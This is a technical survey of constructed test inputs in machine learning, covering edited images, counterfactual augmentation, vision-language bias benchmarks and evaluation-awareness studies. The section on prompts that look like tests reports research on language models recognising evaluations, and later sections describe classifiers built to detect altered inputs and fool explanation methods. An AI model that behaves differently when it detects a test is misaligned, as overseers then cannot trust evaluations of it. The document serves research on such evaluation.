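A developer who edits an image knows which part has changed. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use this knowledge in training. Their method edits the surroundings of an object and keeps the object's label. It then compares the two versions pixel by pixel and builds a mask M, which is 0 where the difference exceeds an automatically chosen threshold and 1 elsewhere. Training minimises

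$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\alpha\,\big\lVert(1-M)\odot\nabla_x f_y(x)\big\rVert^2$$

Here L_cls is the usual penalty for wrong labels, f_y is the score for the correct label, and α sets the strength of the second penalty. The gradient ∇f_y measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score. The second penalty therefore trains the classifier not to base its score on the edited pixels.

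On Waterbirds, accuracy was 62.2% with ordinary training, 71.4% with edited images and 80.7% with edited images and the penalty. The penalty added less than a point on photographs from wildlife cameras and 0.3 points on a task with 200 bird species. It also worked with imprecise masks, since enlarging or shrinking the protected region by 30% lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The background is the shortcut in Waterbirds, and a penalty on background pixels directly discourages the classifier from using it, whether or not those pixels are synthetic. The large gain on that dataset therefore doesn't show that the classifier had been using artifacts. The method also doesn't address the fainter trace that a decoder leaves across the whole image, because the threshold treats those pixels as unedited.

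Penalising dependence on the edited pixels also works only if the edit changes something the classifier should ignore. A HappyFaces developer who wants an expression classifier could edit the word and apply the penalty to those pixels. If the developer edited the mouth instead, the same penalty would train the classifier to ignore the expression.

### Prompts that look like tests

Developers also construct inputs to test how language models behave. For example, they write prompts that give a model a chance to cheat, to see whether it will. If such chances are rare in ordinary use, the chance to cheat and the signs of a constructed prompt will occur together. A model that behaves well may be responding to the chance or to the signs, just as the HappyFaces classifier may respond to the word or to the generator's trace.

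Models can often recognise these signs. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use, and asked questions about which was which. The probability that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random ordinary conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The newest model from each of three major companies did better than that company's older ones. Because the researchers asked directly, the results don't show how often models notice a test unprompted or act differently when they do.

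The measurement also had a generator confound. In a separate experiment, six models judged ordinary conversations in which the same six models had written the replies. Which model wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's replies as the most like ordinary use. The effect remained after another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. Li and colleagues recommend taking the ordinary conversations from the same family of models as the judge, which is a form of the same-generator control.

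Earlier researchers had trained probes like Klein's, which classify a model's internal activity, to tell test questions from ordinary requests. But the test questions were usually in a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and the requests were casual. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this kind of evidence with all four combinations of purpose and format. Devbunova had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite ordinary requests in the test format, and took casual test questions from a dialogue benchmark.

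| Prompt | Probe trained on the two usual cells | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Test, test format | 98.8% classified as tests | 98.5% |
| Test, casual | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary request, test format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary request, casual | 0% | 0% |

The first probe had learned the format, and it was also sensitive to answers that DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in during rewriting. The probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

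The second probe may have learned to distinguish tests from ordinary requests, but the rewritten requests were the only prompts DeepSeek-V3 wrote, so any remaining trace of its style would identify them. Having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the real test questions too would show whether the probe relied on that style.

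## Inputs unlike any real data

However carefully somebody makes a picture of a smiling face with the word SAD, the HappyFaces training set contains nothing like it. A serious objection to the whole method is that this makes the classifier's answer worthless as evidence. The argument has three premises:

1. Training settles what a classifier does only on inputs that resemble the training data.
2. Conflict inputs do not resemble the training data.
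3. Where training has not settled what a classifier does, its answers are no evidence of how it labels real data.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and almost every choice of those numbers gives an image that looks like static. Real images lie near a thin region called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Inputs far from it are called off-manifold.

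### Classifiers that agree on all real data

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a theorem that supports the first premise. It concerns explanation maps, which show how strongly a classifier's output responds to a slight change in each pixel. Suppose real images have D pixels but lie on a manifold with only d dimensions. Take any classifier g whose output changes at a limited rate, and any target map h, suitably scaled. Then another classifier g̃ exists such that, for every real input x,

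$$\tilde g(x)=g(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\nabla_i\tilde g(x)-h_i(x)\big)^2\le\frac dD$$

From any real image, d independent directions lead to other real images, so the outputs on real data fix how the classifier changes along them. Real data don't constrain how it changes along the other D − d directions, which leave the manifold of real images, so whoever builds g̃ can choose those changes to match the target. Each of the d fixed directions adds at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, so the average over all D directions is at most d/D. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 20 independent ways, the average squared error would be at most 0.026.

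The paper illustrates this with a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. To hide the discrimination, the bank adds a third feature, the tax each applicant pays, which is always 0.4 × income. It then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. That quantity is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and anyone who compares them will think gender hardly matters.

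Anders and colleagues also retrained image classifiers so that their explanation maps showed the number 42. The classifiers' accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

An explanation map depends on tiny changes to single pixels, whereas a constructed input changes a whole feature. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked something closer to a test with constructed inputs. LIME and SHAP are popular methods that explain a decision by altering an input many times and recording how the output changes. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell altered inputs from real ones and built it into a classifier:

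$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks altered}\end{cases}$$

The rule f discriminates by race or gender, and the rule ψ uses an irrelevant feature. The classifier applies f to real people and ψ to most of the altered inputs, so the explanations tend to give the irrelevant feature as the reason for its decisions.

A HappyFaces classifier could pass the test in the same way, by labeling collected images by the word and any image with a trace of editing by the expression. A null edit of an ordinary training image wouldn't reveal this, because the expression and the word still match there and both rules give the same label. The developer would need a collected conflict input, or an edited one that the classifier doesn't detect as edited, which is a good reason to make constructed inputs realistic.

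Developers rarely build classifiers to deceive their own tests, but the same thing might happen by accident. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, criticised the common practice of measuring how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the examples and seeing how much accuracy falls. If the data include people's ages and heights, shuffling the ages can pair an age of two with a height of six feet. In their simulations, this measure overstated the importance of correlated features in random forests and neural networks, because the models had to extrapolate to combinations with no training data nearby. One remedy they recommend is to retrain the model without the feature and measure the loss in accuracy.

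Retraining can show whether a task requires a feature, but not whether a particular classifier uses it. In HappyFaces, the word and the expression are completely correlated, so if a developer removes either one, a new classifier can reach full accuracy using the other. Both features then have an importance of zero by this measure, even though the original classifier must use at least one of them.

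### How much does training settle?

The theorem shows that every classifier has a deceptive twin, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Anders and colleagues had to add a term to the training objective to get their 42s.

Evidence suggests that ordinary training determines much of how a network classifies unfamiliar combinations of features. Scimeca and colleagues trained 100 networks on coloured shapes, and all of them favoured colour. If training had not determined how the networks classified inputs with conflicting features, different networks would have favoured different features.

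A network's design and the way it was trained, as well as its training data, affect how it responds to unfamiliar inputs. The visual anagrams revealed large differences between models with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, so a conflict test has to be run on the classifier that the developer means to use.

The first premise is most plausible for tiny changes to individual pixels. Anders and colleagues describe a network's responses in off-manifold directions as essentially random, which would explain why ordinary explanation maps look speckled. But replacing HAPPY with SAD changes many pixels together, in a pattern that the classifier has processed thousands of times.

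### New combinations of familiar parts

If two features are perfectly correlated in the real data, strictly requiring every test input to resemble that data would rule out the only inputs that can separate the features.

As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of an explanation map that lies along the manifold. In the loan example, the honest and disguised classifiers then have identical maps, with weights of about 0.90 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax, so the discrimination is visible again. The drawback is that the honest classifier never used tax, yet its map gives tax 40% of the weight of income because the two vary together in that ratio.

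Suppose expression and word in HappyFaces could vary by degrees. The only direction along the manifold changes both equally, so if a classifier has a pull of a from expression and b from the word, the method gives each feature a weight of (a + b)/2. A pure expression classifier (a = 2, b = 0) and a pure text classifier (a = 0, b = 2) both get weights of 1 and 1, so the method removes the deception by making the two classifiers look the same.

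Being outside the support is also compatible with being close to real data.

| Input | What is unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Smiling face with SAD in the usual typeface | The pairing |
| The same, with a faint seam around the word | The pairing and the seam |
| Smiling face with every pixel shifted slightly to mislead the classifier | A fine pattern across the whole image |
| Static | Everything |

The HappyFaces training set contains many smiles and many copies of the word SAD. The early layers of a convolutional network process small regions, so the first input in the table gives them nothing new. Only the layers that combine distant regions receive something unlike the training data. The objection is much stronger for static, which is unlike the training data at every layer.

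### What a classifier computes on real data

The third premise relies on an ambiguity. If "what it computes on real data" means the labels it assigns, then an expression classifier and a text classifier compute the same thing on HappyFaces. They differ only on the missing combinations, and a conflict input is direct evidence of how a classifier labels those.

The phrase "which feature a classifier uses" could also refer to the processing inside the classifier. In that case, a conflict input provides indirect evidence, which depends on the classifier handling conflict inputs much as it handles ordinary ones. Slack and colleagues designed a classifier that handles the two differently. Researchers can investigate whether ordinary models do too.

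In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) used pictures that contradict expectations to test eleven vision-language models, which take a picture and text and answer in words. One picture shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They measured each model's preference for the visible answer over the expected one, then transferred internal activity between runs on the intact picture and an edited version to find where in the model that preference arose.

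Information about the unexpected object moved from the image positions to the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, and information about expected objects took the same path. In most models, a small set of attention heads (components that move information between positions) then wrote this information into the answer. Disabling the 20 most important heads reversed between 2% and 25% of the answers that had followed the picture, depending on the model. Disabling random sets of heads reversed at most 6.5%.

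This is evidence against a separate mechanism for conflicts, at least in these models. The same may not be true of an image classifier with fixed labels. In several models, disabling the heads also changed few answers, so other components probably carry much of the evidence.

Vankadaru and DuTell also tested whether the two influences interact, as measured by the coefficient c in the earlier formula for HappyFaces. They blurred the pictures to varying degrees and measured how strongly each model expected the usual answer without a picture. In 11 of 13 analyses, the interaction stayed within a bound they had set in advance, meaning that a clearer picture helped by a similar amount on the log-odds scale whether the expectation was weak or strong. But clarity and expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in answers, so they are of little use for predicting the answer to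 any single picture.

### True to the model or true to the data

A similar dispute concerns Shapley values, which divide a classifier's score for one input among that input's features. Calculating them requires the average score when only some of the features are known, so the other features have to be filled in. One method draws their values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features, which can put the word SAD on a smiling face. The other draws them only from examples that match the known features, which keeps every input realistic.

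Suppose a classifier that uses only the expression (a = 2) receives a smiling face with HAPPY. Half the images in the dataset are happy. A feature's credit is how much learning it raises the expected score, averaged over both orders in which the two features can be learned.

| | Drawn from the whole dataset | Drawn from matching examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Average score, only the word known | 0 | 2 |
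| Average score, only the expression known | 2 | 2 |
| Score, both known | 2 | 2 |
| Credit for the word | 0 | 1 |
| Credit for the expression | 2 | 1 |

The realistic version gives half the credit to a word that the classifier ignores. It would divide the credit the same way for a classifier that used only that word.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that the choice in the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's program responds to. A biologist who trains a model to learn about a disease wants to know which genes carry information about it, including genes the model could have used but didn't.

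Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) defend the use of unrealistic inputs in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*. They distinguish a property in the world from the number that a program receives as its record. A woman's age can't change without other parts of her life changing too, but someone can change the age on a form and leave the other entries alone. The program depends only on the form, so they consider it legitimate to change one entry independently, as a conflict test requires.

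Forms that were impossible when the bank trained its program can later become ordinary, so a defender of realistic inputs can't assume that the program's behaviour on them will never affect anybody. In the loan example, the false weights on income and tax do no harm as long as everyone pays 40%. If the government lowers the rate to 30%, an applicant with an income of 1 on the bank's scale gets an extra 1,000 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 100 points, which overwhelms everything else in the score. Shortcuts cause trouble for the same reason, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner.

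Psychologists had a version of this argument decades earlier. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), Egon Brunswik objected to experiments that vary every cue independently. Cues such as size and distance are related in the world where people learn to use them, so he doubted that results from artificial combinations would apply outside the laboratory. He wanted experimenters to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. In one study, he had a student estimate the size of whatever they happened to be looking at during ordinary activities.

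A representative sample of HappyFaces would contain no smiling faces with the word SAD, so it couldn't show which feature a classifier uses. It would show how well the classifier works under present conditions, which a conflict test can't. If the intended concept is the expression, a classifier that always follows the word will fail every conflict input. But if conflicts make up only one in 1,000 of the images it classifies in use, they will add just 0.1 percentage points to its error rate. A developer needs the conflict test to find out that the classifier depends on the word, and a representative sample to estimate how often this will cause mistakes.

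### Explanations that have to look realistic

Counterfactual explanations are often restricted to the data manifold because an unrestricted search for a small change that flips the output often ends in a faint pattern of pixels that means nothing to a person. Nobody has a formula for the manifold, so methods that impose the restriction approximate it with an image generator. Some convert the image to the generator's internal code and search among codes, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. Others add noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model, and calculate which changes to the image would alter the classifier's output after this cleaning. This suppresses changes that the diffusion model would remove as noise.

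This can hide the feature that a classifier uses. If the generator learned only from HappyFaces, every unsmiling face it draws well will carry the word SAD. A search that starts from a happy image will end with both features changed, whether the classifier uses the expression, the word or both. The two pictures may look natural, but the features remain confounded, as they do in backtracking counterfactuals.

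Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) that researchers have paid too much attention to picture quality and keeping changes small. Image editing aims for a good picture, but an explanation has to show how the classifier works. They value a poor picture that correctly shows the feature the classifier uses over a good one that doesn't.

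One test of this used simple images of a square on a plain background. The square's brightness was supposed to determine the class, but the background covered more pixels and its brightness was correlated with the square's, so the classifier learned to use the background. A good explanation should therefore change the background. The table compares a new method, SCE, with three existing methods that all use the manifold constraint.

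| Method | Searches that flipped the label | Background changed, relative to the correct rate | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3% | 37% | 0% |
| DiME | 32% | 0% | 9% |
| FastDiME | 24% | 7% | −3% |
| SCE | 100% | 104% | 93% |

The last column shows how much the classifier's error rate fell after a simulated user, who knew the right answers, used the explanations to correct its training data. FastDiME's explanations made the classifier slightly worse.

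Staying on the manifold was clearly not enough to reveal the background, but the experiment doesn't show that this constraint hid it, because SCE stays on the manifold too. SCE also smooths the classifier's responses, limits how much of the image can change, and makes each new explanation differ from the previous ones. Without the smoothing, SCE flipped only 2% of the labels, so the older methods probably failed because their searches got stuck.

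SCE performed worse without the manifold constraint, with the share of searches that flipped the label falling from 100% to 48.5%. Of the images that flipped it, only 41% also flipped the label of a second network trained to imitate the classifier, compared with 96% with the constraint. The rest probably depended on quirks of one network. The constraint therefore helps exclude meaningless pixel patterns, provided that the generator can produce the features separately.

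Bender and colleagues also used tissue images in which every malignant sample came from one hospital and every benign sample from another. SCE again did better than the other methods, but removed only 22% of the errors. This complete confounding may be part of the reason, although tissue images are also much harder to edit than plain squares.

### Clean pictures of unfamiliar things

A picture can look like an ordinary photograph and still show something that training data almost never contain. In a picture of a five-legged dog, for example, the fur, the grass and each leg may look normal. Researchers use such pictures to test whether vision-language models base their answers on the image or on facts learned in training. On ordinary photographs of dogs, a model that counts the legs and a model that relies on the usual number will both answer four.

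Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. They added a leg to 91 animals, giving 23 birds three legs and 68 mammals five, and had people reject unclear pictures. The models had correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images, but they counted the altered animals' legs correctly only 2.12% of the time. Average accuracy was 17.05% across the benchmark's seven categories, which also include logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids.

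In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They mostly kept the numbers small to make counting easy. The same generator made both pictures in each pair, which reduces the risk that models respond to traces it leaves in them.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents PriVE-Bench, which covers missing parts, counting, fashion, common objects and brain scans. Its prompts draw attention to the usual fact before asking about the picture, so the test measures how well a model resists a misleading hint as well as how much it relies on memory.

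| Test | Ordinary pictures correct | Altered pictures correct | Usual but wrong answer on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, average of five models | 100% | 17.1% | 75.7% |
| CounterCount, average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |
| PriVE-Bench, GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| PriVE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% |

In CounterCount, 77% of the wrong answers on altered pictures were the usual number, compared with about a third if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. The difficulty of counting also explains some of the errors, since accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not decline this way, presumably because the models could recall the larger numbers.

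In two studies, making the pictures stranger improved the models' accuracy. It should have lowered accuracy if the models were failing because the pictures are strange, as the off-manifold objection suggests. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. When Vo and colleagues removed or replaced the backgrounds, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. Both changes made the pictures less like photographs, but they also made the subjects harder to recognise. Accuracy should improve in this way if recognising the subject triggers the remembered answer.

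Unfamiliar pictures don't always cause failure, either. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects and asked three smaller models questions such as what colour a blue strawberry was. The models were right 82–84% of the time, compared with 82–87% for objects in their normal colours. When the question was about the colour of *most* strawberries, showing a blue one reduced accuracy from 84–87% to 38–47%, because the models relied too much on the picture. These images show single objects on white backgrounds, so colour fills a large part of them, whereas an extra leg is a small detail. How much a model relies on memory in one task is therefore weak evidence of how much it does in another.

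### What the human baseline establishes

People got 98.9% of the ordinary CounterCount pictures right and 97.5% of the altered ones. This shows that the altered pictures contain enough visible evidence for the intended answer, so the extra ears are not hidden or drawn ambiguously. People have seen few rabbits with four ears, so the result also shows that viewers can handle an unfamiliar combination of features.

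The 97.5% score is based on the majority answer of 25 people who saw each picture for a few seconds, so it doesn't show that a typical person would score that high. If each viewer had independently had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would still have been right about 98% of the time. The score is therefore better evidence about the pictures than about the size of the gap between a person and a model. In the study by Vo and colleagues, people with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, which is well above the models' average but suggests that some of the material was difficult.

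The main PriVE-Bench results include no human scores, and this matters most for the brain scans. Sun and colleagues copied the tumour region from one type of MRI scan into another type of scan of the same slice, producing an image that no scanner would make. If a model fails to detect the mismatch, it may have relied on what is typical of such scans, or it may never have learned how the two types differ. Results from trained radiologists would at least show whether the mismatch is visible.

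Researchers also need to test the model itself, because human success doesn't show that a model can detect the evidence. Vo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of such models' vision components, and these classifiers could determine the number of legs with 95% accuracy. The output therefore contained information about the number of legs, but the models' answers didn't reflect it. The components must have come from models with public weights, since outsiders can't inspect the five that did so badly.

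Wang and colleagues' experiment with worked examples is another test of ability. A few examples in a prompt are unlikely to teach a model to count, so if they correct its answers, it could probably count already. If the examples only taught the answer format, they should help as much with ordinary pictures as with altered ones. For a model with 32 billion parameters, 16 examples raised accuracy by 15.1 points on altered pictures and lowered it by 1.6 on ordinary ones. The results for counting were less clear. The largest model gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an unreliable ability to count.

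Vo and colleagues found that examples of altered animals did not help, and some models questioned whether the examples were valid. Wang and colleagues used different models, mixed ordinary and altered pictures in their examples, and balanced the answers. Making the evidence easier to see has also had mixed results. In PriVE-Bench, an enlarged view of the relevant region raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points. For five of the six open models, accuracy fell with either aid, cropping or enlarging.

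### Newer models

The 2% result is for models from early 2025. ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, lists scores from 21.4 to 77.4 for later models on the same benchmark, so the best of them have overcome much of the problem.

CounterCount includes two closed models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of all 16 models on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. The open model Gemma 4 31B reached 64.6% on the altered pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these results. Turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points. The models were less accurate when parts were missing than when there were extra ones. When the editor removed something, such as one of a dog's four legs, the models gave the usual number about two-thirds of the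 time.

Vankadaru and DuTell tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on pictures like the pirate with the eagle. All three were more likely to follow the picture when it was clearer. When given only the part of the picture containing the unexpected object, they kept the visible answer in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 30% to 51% for a random part of the same size. Their answers therefore depended heavily on the object itself, not just on the general strangeness of the scene.

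The same study found a problem that affects any constructed input. Many models shrink a picture before processing it, which can remove much of an edit. For three of the open models, blur and noise had almost no effect on the answers when applied to the full-size picture, but had a clear effect when applied after the picture had been reduced to the model's input size. A developer who finds that an edit makes no difference should therefore check that it is still present after resizing.

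## Training on constructed inputs, and who decides their labels

A developer can show a HappyFaces classifier a smiling face with the word SAD to see which label it gives. To train on that picture, the developer also needs the correct label. Neither the classifier nor the labelled set shows which label is correct, so someone who knows what the classifier is for has to choose it.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, give an example from industry. Laboratories test whether a chemical is toxic by counting follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, in the ovaries of rats whose mothers received it. A program has to tell primordial follicles from growing ones. Growing follicles are usually larger, but biologists define the stage by the layers of cells around the egg. Of 1,507 images, 82% show a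 small primordial follicle or a large growing one, so a rule based only on size would be right for those images. The other 272 are conflict inputs, and their labels follow from the biological definition. If the laboratory instead wanted to know how much space the follicles take up, size would be the intended concept.

Adding constructed inputs with suitable labels to the training data is known as counterfactual augmentation.

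### Conflict inputs with no agreed label

Some conflict inputs have no label that everyone would accept. Geirhos and colleagues showed people a cat with elephant skin and told them there was no right answer. A smiling face with the word SAD should be labelled happy if the aim is to record people's moods, but perhaps sad if the aim is to sort greeting cards by message. An enthusiastic film review that ends with "3 stars out of 10" may be sarcastic, or the rating may be a mistake.

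The developer can leave such inputs out, but then the training data say nothing about how to treat them.

The developer could also label each conflict input as half happy and half sad, which pushes the score towards zero in both conflict cells. If both scores are zero, the earlier formula, s = d + aE + bT + cET, gives a = b, so this seemingly neutral label is in effect a decision that the expression and the word should count equally. With a third label, such as "unclear", the classifier could refer the image to a person, but it would have to learn to recognise conflicts. Ensembles trained to disagree on generated images don't need labels for those images, though somebody still has to choose which classifier to keep.

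A few labels on conflict inputs can determine which rule the classifier learns, so the people who assign them choose that rule for everyone who later uses the classifier. If five labellers split three to two, a majority vote hides the disagreement, so the developer should keep the individual answers.

### Film reviews rewritten by people

Augmentation with human edits began with Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They assigned each film review the opposite label, then asked an editor to revise the review to fit it, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, which left 1,707 pairs of reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

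The table shows accuracy on the original and revised test reviews. The linear classifier adds up weights for individual words, while BERT had already been trained on a large amount of other text.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
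| 3,400, half of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The linear classifier had learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Editors had no reason to change either word, so "horror" now appeared in both a negative review and its positive revision, and it stopped predicting the label. Adding the revisions to the training data improved accuracy on revised reviews much more than adding the same number of original reviews did. It lowered accuracy on original reviews only slightly, by 1.4 points for the linear classifier and 1.7 for BERT.

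The revised test set favours classifiers trained on the mixture, because the same pool of editors wrote the revised training reviews. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, so a classifier might learn a separate rule for each, as it can with photographs and synthetic images. Results on other texts are better evidence of the benefit. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, classifiers trained on the mixture did better than those trained on the same number of original reviews. BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 points.

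### No general gain in language inference

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for natural language inference, where a program labels a pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Three other workers checked the label of each edited pair. When the three disagreed, the researchers chose the label themselves.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 8,300 of these pairs, made up of 1,700 originals and their edits. They also trained it on 8,300 ordinary pairs from the same source. They then tested the models on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with more varied kinds of text.

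The edited set did better than the 1,700 original pairs alone but no better than the ordinary set, so the edits helped no more than other new examples would have. A likely reason is that small edits repeat most of the original wording. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

In one test, models trained with the edits did worse than models trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which introduces a negation but leaves the right answer unchanged. Huang and colleagues concluded that crowdsourced edits, as researchers were then collecting them, had no obvious value as training data, but they still recommended edited examples for testing.

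### Edits that change only some of the relevant features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain such mixed results with a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature is a number that averages μ_j·y and has independent random noise with a variance of 1. A linear classifier predicts y from a weighted sum of the features, and least squares gives the weights

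$$w=\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[xy]=\frac{\mu}{1+\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

Every feature that varies with the label gets a weight, whether or not the designers meant the classifier to use it.

In HappyFaces, suppose a smile shows in the mouth with strength 0.6 and in the eyes with strength 0.8, and the word has strength 1. The squares of these strengths add up to 2, so the weights are 0.6/3 = 0.20, 0.8/3 = 0.27 and 1/3 = 0.33.

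An ideal edit reverses the mouth, the eyes and the label but leaves the word unchanged. Across the originals and edits, HAPPY occurs equally often with each label, so the word's average product with the label is zero. Its average product with the mouth and with the eyes is also zero. The word's weight thus falls to 0, and the other two rise to 0.6/2 = 0.30 and 0.8/2 = 0.40.

Suppose the editor changes only the mouth. Like the word, the eyes then stay the same while the label changes, so they lose their weight too. The mouth gets a weight of 0.6/1.36 = 0.44. The next table adds the resulting accuracy when the word matches the expression, is neutral, or is the opposite.

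| Edits in training | Weights (mouth, eyes, word) | Matching word | Neutral word | Opposite word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.27, 0.33 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Mouth and eyes | 0.30, 0.40, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Mouth only | 0.44, 0, 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Eyes only | 0, 0.49, 0 | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Editing only the mouth is worse than not editing at all when the word is neutral, but much better when the word is the opposite one. Whether incomplete edits help therefore depends on the inputs the classifier will receive in use.

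Joshi and He studied the neutral case. They measured error as the average squared difference from the output of the ideal classifier. Without edits, this error is 1/6. Let m be the squared strength of the edited features, with the squared strengths of all the relevant features adding up to 1. The error with incomplete edits is then

$$\frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}$$

which exceeds 1/6 when m is below one half. For the mouth, m is 0.36 and the error is 0.24. For the eyes, m is 0.64 and the error is 0.11. Joshi and He put the break-even point at about 0.77, but their calculation omits the correlation between the edited and unedited features. Their qualitative conclusion still holds.

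### Testing the explanation on real edits

Joshi and He sorted the human edits for language inference by type, such as replacing a word or inserting a phrase. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

| Training set | Tested on word swaps | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
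| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| With word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| With insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

As the model predicts, training on edits of one type improved accuracy on that type and reduced it on others. The negation test had only 80 examples, so its figures are less certain. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples but included more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose.

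Training on edits doesn't always cause this damage. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, training with word swaps improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits. Similarly, when edits made up a tenth of 7,000 language-inference examples, most of the losses on other types of edit disappeared. A large share of ordinary examples seems to keep a model using the features that the editors didn't change.

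This may also explain why edits helped less as the data grew. In language inference, edited pairs improved accuracy on MNLI when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, but ordinary pairs did better in larger sets. Adding ordinary pairs brings in more relevant features, while editors may keep making the same kinds of change.

Editing habits can also create or strengthen a shortcut. An easy way to make one sentence contradict another is to insert "not". Most of the original pairs that contained a negation word were already contradictions, and the edits strengthened this pattern. Joshi and He tested the models on MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training with edits.

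### Edits written by language models

Language models make edits easier to produce, and researchers hoped they would also make the edits more varied. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) searched millions of sentences for ones with the opposite verdict to a review, then told GPT-3 to use words from them when rewriting the review. They edited the same 1,700 film reviews as Kaushik and colleagues and added the results to a larger training set. Accuracy on SST2, another set of film reviews, was 84.6% without edits, 88.2% with the human edits and 90.8% with the GPT-3 edits. The human edits still worked better for test reviews that people had edited. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) likewise found that looser rewrites were more useful than minimal ones for training sentiment classifiers, provided they stayed fairly close to the original.

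A looser rewrite gives the classifier more to learn from but also makes more changes to features other than the target, so an edit that is good for training may be bad for testing.

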